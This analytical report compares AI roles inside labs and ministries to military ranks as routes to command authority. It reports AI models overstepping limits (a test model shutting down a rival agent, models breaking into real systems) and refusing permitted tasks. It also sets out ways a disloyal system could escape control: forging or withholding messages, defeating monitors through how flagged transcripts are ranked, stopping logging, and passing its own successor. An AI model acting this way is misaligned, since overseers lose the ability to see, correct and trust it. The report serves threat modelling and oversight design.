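The best evidence about what AI systems do today comes from AI laboratories. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls a task *privileged* if it materially shapes a developer's research or the infrastructure behind it. The paper lists six such tasks: AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, research on alignment and safety, and maintaining the core systems on which the company builds and runs its models. It includes any model that does any of this work, even if customers can buy the same model. This focus on the model's role suits a comparison with rank, because a general's power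 also comes from his post, even if many other people could do the job.

A system that maintains the infrastructure is like a quartermaster, who can't order an attack but can leave a regiment without fuel. Kwon and Casper say an internal research system might be able to launch training runs, change experimental code and modify the systems that serve customers. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite an AI system's standing instructions. If an AI system had those permissions, it could change the instructions other systems work under, a power over orders that a quartermaster lacks.

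iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that a single switch at Anthropic, meant only for the company's own staff, turned off both the filters against help with biological weapons and the logging that would have revealed the problem. By mistake, the filters were off for 11 months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations and found no clear malicious use. No AI system caused the failure, but one that managed such settings could keep overseers from learning that there was a problem.

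An AI system that directs other agents is the nearest thing to a commander. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research AI does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic reported these figures about itself. It built the 26% measure by examining Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

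On the scale Anthropic used, from the research group Epoch AI, a system "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general request while a human supervises. Leading a task in this sense doesn't require command over anyone else. Anthropic says Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area it measured. The figures also don't show how many of the 30,000 agents take instructions from another agent. Kwon and Casper describe arrangements in which one AI system decides which others to use, with little human oversight. OpenAI's agents improvised a similar arrangement in July, when one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.

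An AI agent that directs other agents may have more obedient subordinates than a general does. Kwon and Casper say AI companies often use "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request, for internal research. Such a model probably won't refuse an unlawful order, whereas a soldier might.

An AI system that trains and evaluates new models corresponds to a head of personnel. AI does a good deal of this work, though mostly as an assistant. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. METR spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers still in control, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".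 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of another METR conclusion, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Time pressure may lead institutions to give AI more of the personnel work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The obvious way to speed it up is to let AI do more of the reviewing. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic allowed 24 hours for alignment tests before giving its staff wide use of Claude Mythos Preview. This resembles an army promoting officers after a one-day exam, which would make it rely heavily on whoever wrote the questions.

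The staff's opinion of the models also matters, because people who believe a system has made them much more productive will tend to trust it, whether or not they are right. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so either the employees were exaggerating or their extra output improved the models less than they thought.

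Outsiders can rarely check which permissions a system has. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose how long their models work without a human steering them and which uses the companies prohibit, such as letting a model release code unsupervised or alter its own weights. One of the four disclosures they consider most urgent is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That share would be a better measure of how far AI holds the personnel post than the 26% figure is. In a list of complaints reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that the compliance framework the company wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

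### Weapons

An AI system that operates a weapon is like a gunner, or like a battalion commander if it controls many weapons at once. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for a human. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve every shot. Armed forces keep secret much of what their newer systems can do, so outsiders can't tell how many of those systems may choose targets alone.

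When comparing a military system with a commander, who can give the system orders matters more than what it can do. Some systems only advise, as the one on the USS *Vincennes* did. Even a drone that picks its own targets does a gunner's job, because somebody else decides where to send it and when the mission ends. The robots in Davidson and colleagues' story about Nathan Reeves could take the White House because Reeves had decided whom they would obey.

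### How developers judge the danger

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that this category includes models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, and that recent hacking incidents involving Anthropic's models prompted the change. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes tests that Anthropic designed to bring out bad behaviour. In one, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 used its access to shut down a rival agent, though nobody had given it authority over that agent.

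Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that, for misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, catastrophic harm is less likely from external use than from internal use. A model has far more users outside the company than inside it, so Anthropic evidently thinks that where a model works can matter more than how many people it talks to. That supports the premise of the comparison with rank. Anthropic says its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from internal use, even where the harm would be irreversible. It is less sure about unnoticed misalignment that affects everything a model does. It considers such misalignment very unlikely, but calls a catastrophe from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

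Outside reviewers have broadly agreed about the level of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive private data, concludes that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which concerns AI help that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

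A threshold about speed does not measure whether the models are loyal, but it does suggest that AI systems are taking over more of the personnel post while the company still rates the danger as low. The August rating also covers only models up to 15 July, and Anthropic finished training at least two more internal models between August and October.

Some of the checking has been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. According to iXBT, Anthropic also gave internal documents to Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, and asked it whether the report was honest. Mythos 5 called the report mostly candid, but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified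 and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Mythos 5's review is mildly encouraging because a model that wanted to look safe would have had little reason to write it, but a model could also criticise small faults to make its silence about larger ones more believable.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also explains why the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests. It blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. (According to Calvin, whose complaints Zvi lists, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later walked the letter back.) Neither fault amounts to ambition, but an agent that will do harm to finish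 a narrow task is a poor choice to put in charge of other agents.

### Six roles and six advantages

The table rates each role as an institution would normally define it, before the system forges anything or breaks in anywhere. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably move up or down a level.

| Role | Routine obedience | Credibility | Reach | Knowledge of others' leanings | Power to block messages | Power over appointments |
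|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising leaders | Weak: the leader decides | Strong: the leader already trusts it | Weak: it has one listener, or a few | Some: it hears what the leader hears | Some: it can leave facts out of a briefing | Some: it can recommend people |
| Handling messages | Some: it relays orders that people obey | Some: it borrows the sender's | Strong: it writes to everyone | Strong: it reads everyone's complaints | Strong: it can delay or drop a message | Weak: it only does the paperwork |
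| Running infrastructure | Weak: staff give it requests | Weak: people trust it only about machines | Some: it can change what every computer runs | Some: records show what people do | Strong: it controls accounts and logs | Some: it grants access but not jobs |
| Directing agents | Strong, over agents: developers train them to comply | Some: agents trust the channel | Strong: it can instruct thousands at once | Some: it reads the agents' reports | Some: it decides what each agent hears | Strong: it chooses which agent does what |
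| Training and evaluating successors | Weak: the new model isn't at work yet | Some: people rely on its test results | Strong but slow: every copy inherits the training | Strong: it can test a model repeatedly | Some: it can leave out a failed test | Strong: it helps shape and select the next model |
| Operating weapons | Weak: people give way from fear | Some: everyone can see a tank | Weak: it affects those nearby | Weak: sensors don't show opinions | Some: it can guard or destroy a transmitter | Weak: it has no say in who serves |

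Counting the strong ratings would be misleading. A system that directs agents gets three of them, but all three concern machines, and it might not be able to get a person to do even a simple task. Weapons score badly because the six advantages describe how a plotter gets other people to act, but in Togo in 1963 a few armed men hardly needed anyone else.

### A ministry's correspondence

Suppose an AI system sorts a ministry's incoming mail, drafts replies for officials to sign, passes memos between departments and arranges meetings. It has no authority to give orders, but after a few months of reading memos it would know which officials resent the minister and which suspect each other. The Cherry Blossom Society had to guess at such attitudes in 1930s Tokyo and got them wrong.

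If the system sent an order in the minister's name, the order would have to take effect before anyone phoned the minister to check it. If the order goes to ten departments and each has a 10% chance per hour of phoning, the chance that nobody has phoned is 35% after one hour and 1.5% after four. If the order looks so ordinary that each department has only a 1% chance per hour of phoning, those figures become 90% and 67%. The system could therefore keep issuing routine instructions for much longer than dramatic ones.

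An AI system that handled all of a ministry's written messages could withhold a message more safely than it could forge one. If it forged an order to ten departments, any of them might question it, but if it withheld a warning, only the sender would be likely to wonder why nobody had replied. The system could also stop written messages from senior officials, whereas Stauffenberg could send orders but couldn't stop his superiors' messages.

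An AI system that controls which reports officials see is most useful for a plan that needs people to do nothing. A security officer who never sees a report can't act on it, so no one has to frighten or persuade him. But officials also watch the news and talk to each other. Once an event is public, the system can't hide it from them, and it has no authority to tell them how to respond.

### A laboratory's agents

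Suppose a system divides research work among several thousand agents at an AI laboratory. Most of the human staff receive only a progress report from it. Like Reeves's robots, the agents carry out instructions without waiting to see what the others do. They can't ask a person about an odd task unless developers have given them a way to do so.

The director's main obstacle is monitoring that it doesn't control. Anthropic says that every action by the agents on its platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system scans the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which sends about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to humans.

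If a disloyal director's agents produced 20 flagged transcripts in a week and staff chose the 50 they read at random, they would have about a 1% chance of reading even one of the 20. But Anthropic sends staff the highest-priority cases, so the real chance depends almost entirely on how the automated review ranks those 20. A person could read one within days if the review recognises what they are; otherwise, the other safeguards have to work. The system that does the ranking determines which bad news reaches a human, and in this respect it may have more power than the system directing the agents.

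Monitoring of this kind can fail. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. The agents might also obstruct the director. ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 sometimes refused tasks it had permission to do, or negotiated over their scope, because it judged them harmful. This behavior would help a laboratory whose agents were taking orders from a disloyal system, though it is a nuisance for a developer in normal times.

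The director could also take control of less than a general could. Machines do much of a laboratory's work, so a system that commanded them might get control of its research, its computers and its next model. But it couldn't make the staff come to work or the electricity company keep supplying power. The ministry's system, by contrast, deals with people who together can do anything the state can do, but it has to deceive them to get them to do anything their superiors haven't ordered.

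### A ranking

The following ranking is this report's own inference, not the finding of any study. It orders the roles by how closely they resemble command authority, not by how much damage a system could do in them.

Directing agents comes closest to command authority over machines, followed by training and evaluating successors, then running infrastructure. A system that directs agents has almost full command, because its developers recognise its right to give instructions and the agents follow them without requiring reasons. Training could have deeper and longer-lasting effects, but it works slowly, and humans still make the most important contributions. If AI systems take over those contributions, training should move to the top, since a system that set its subordinates' goals would hardly need to give them orders. A system that runs the infrastructure can stop an agent or change its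 settings, but everyone expects it to serve other people's plans.

Handling an institution's messages brings an AI system closest to command authority over people, followed by advising leaders and then operating weapons. None of the three is command authority, because officials and soldiers recognise no duty to obey the system itself. Handling messages ranks first because it reaches everyone in the institution and works even when the leader would object. For anything the leader might agree to, such as giving the system wider permissions, advising ranks higher because the orders it obtains are genuine. Operating weapons ranks last because fear can drive staff out of a ministry but is a poor way to get them to run it.

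Which list matters more depends on who does the work. In a ministry where clerks still issue the payments and soldiers still guard the doors, the system that handles messages comes closer to having a general's authority. In a laboratory where agents do most of the engineering, the system that directs those agents comes closer. Any ministry that replaces its clerks with agents will shift in the same direction.

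Two roles together can be worse than either alone, especially if one removes the check on the other. An official who receives a strange order can ring the minister to check it, but if the system that sent the order also writes the minister's briefings, it may have prepared him to agree. Agents under a disloyal director risk exposure as long as someone else keeps the records, but a director that also runs the infrastructure might be able to stop the logging, as a mistaken setting did at Anthropic. A model that both trains and grades its successor can pass one that should fail. The chief of staff's system has no force of its own, but its power would be much closer to a general's if armed robots obeyed any message in the right form.

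Using the same AI system to run agents and monitor them looks like the most urgent of these, because laboratories already have the agents and rely on automated review. Developers can split the jobs between systems with separate permissions and have people outside the chain of command read some of the records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Those evaluators would be most useful if they also chose some transcripts at random, rather than reading only the 50 that the review escalates.

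Separating permissions provides less protection if the same model or closely related models fill all the posts. Anthropic's models already lead a quarter of its research, and they have searched millions of its contractors' conversations for misuse and reviewed its risk report. Humans supervised this work, and there is no sign that the models coordinated. But an auditor who examined each job separately could miss a fault that all the models had acquired from similar training.
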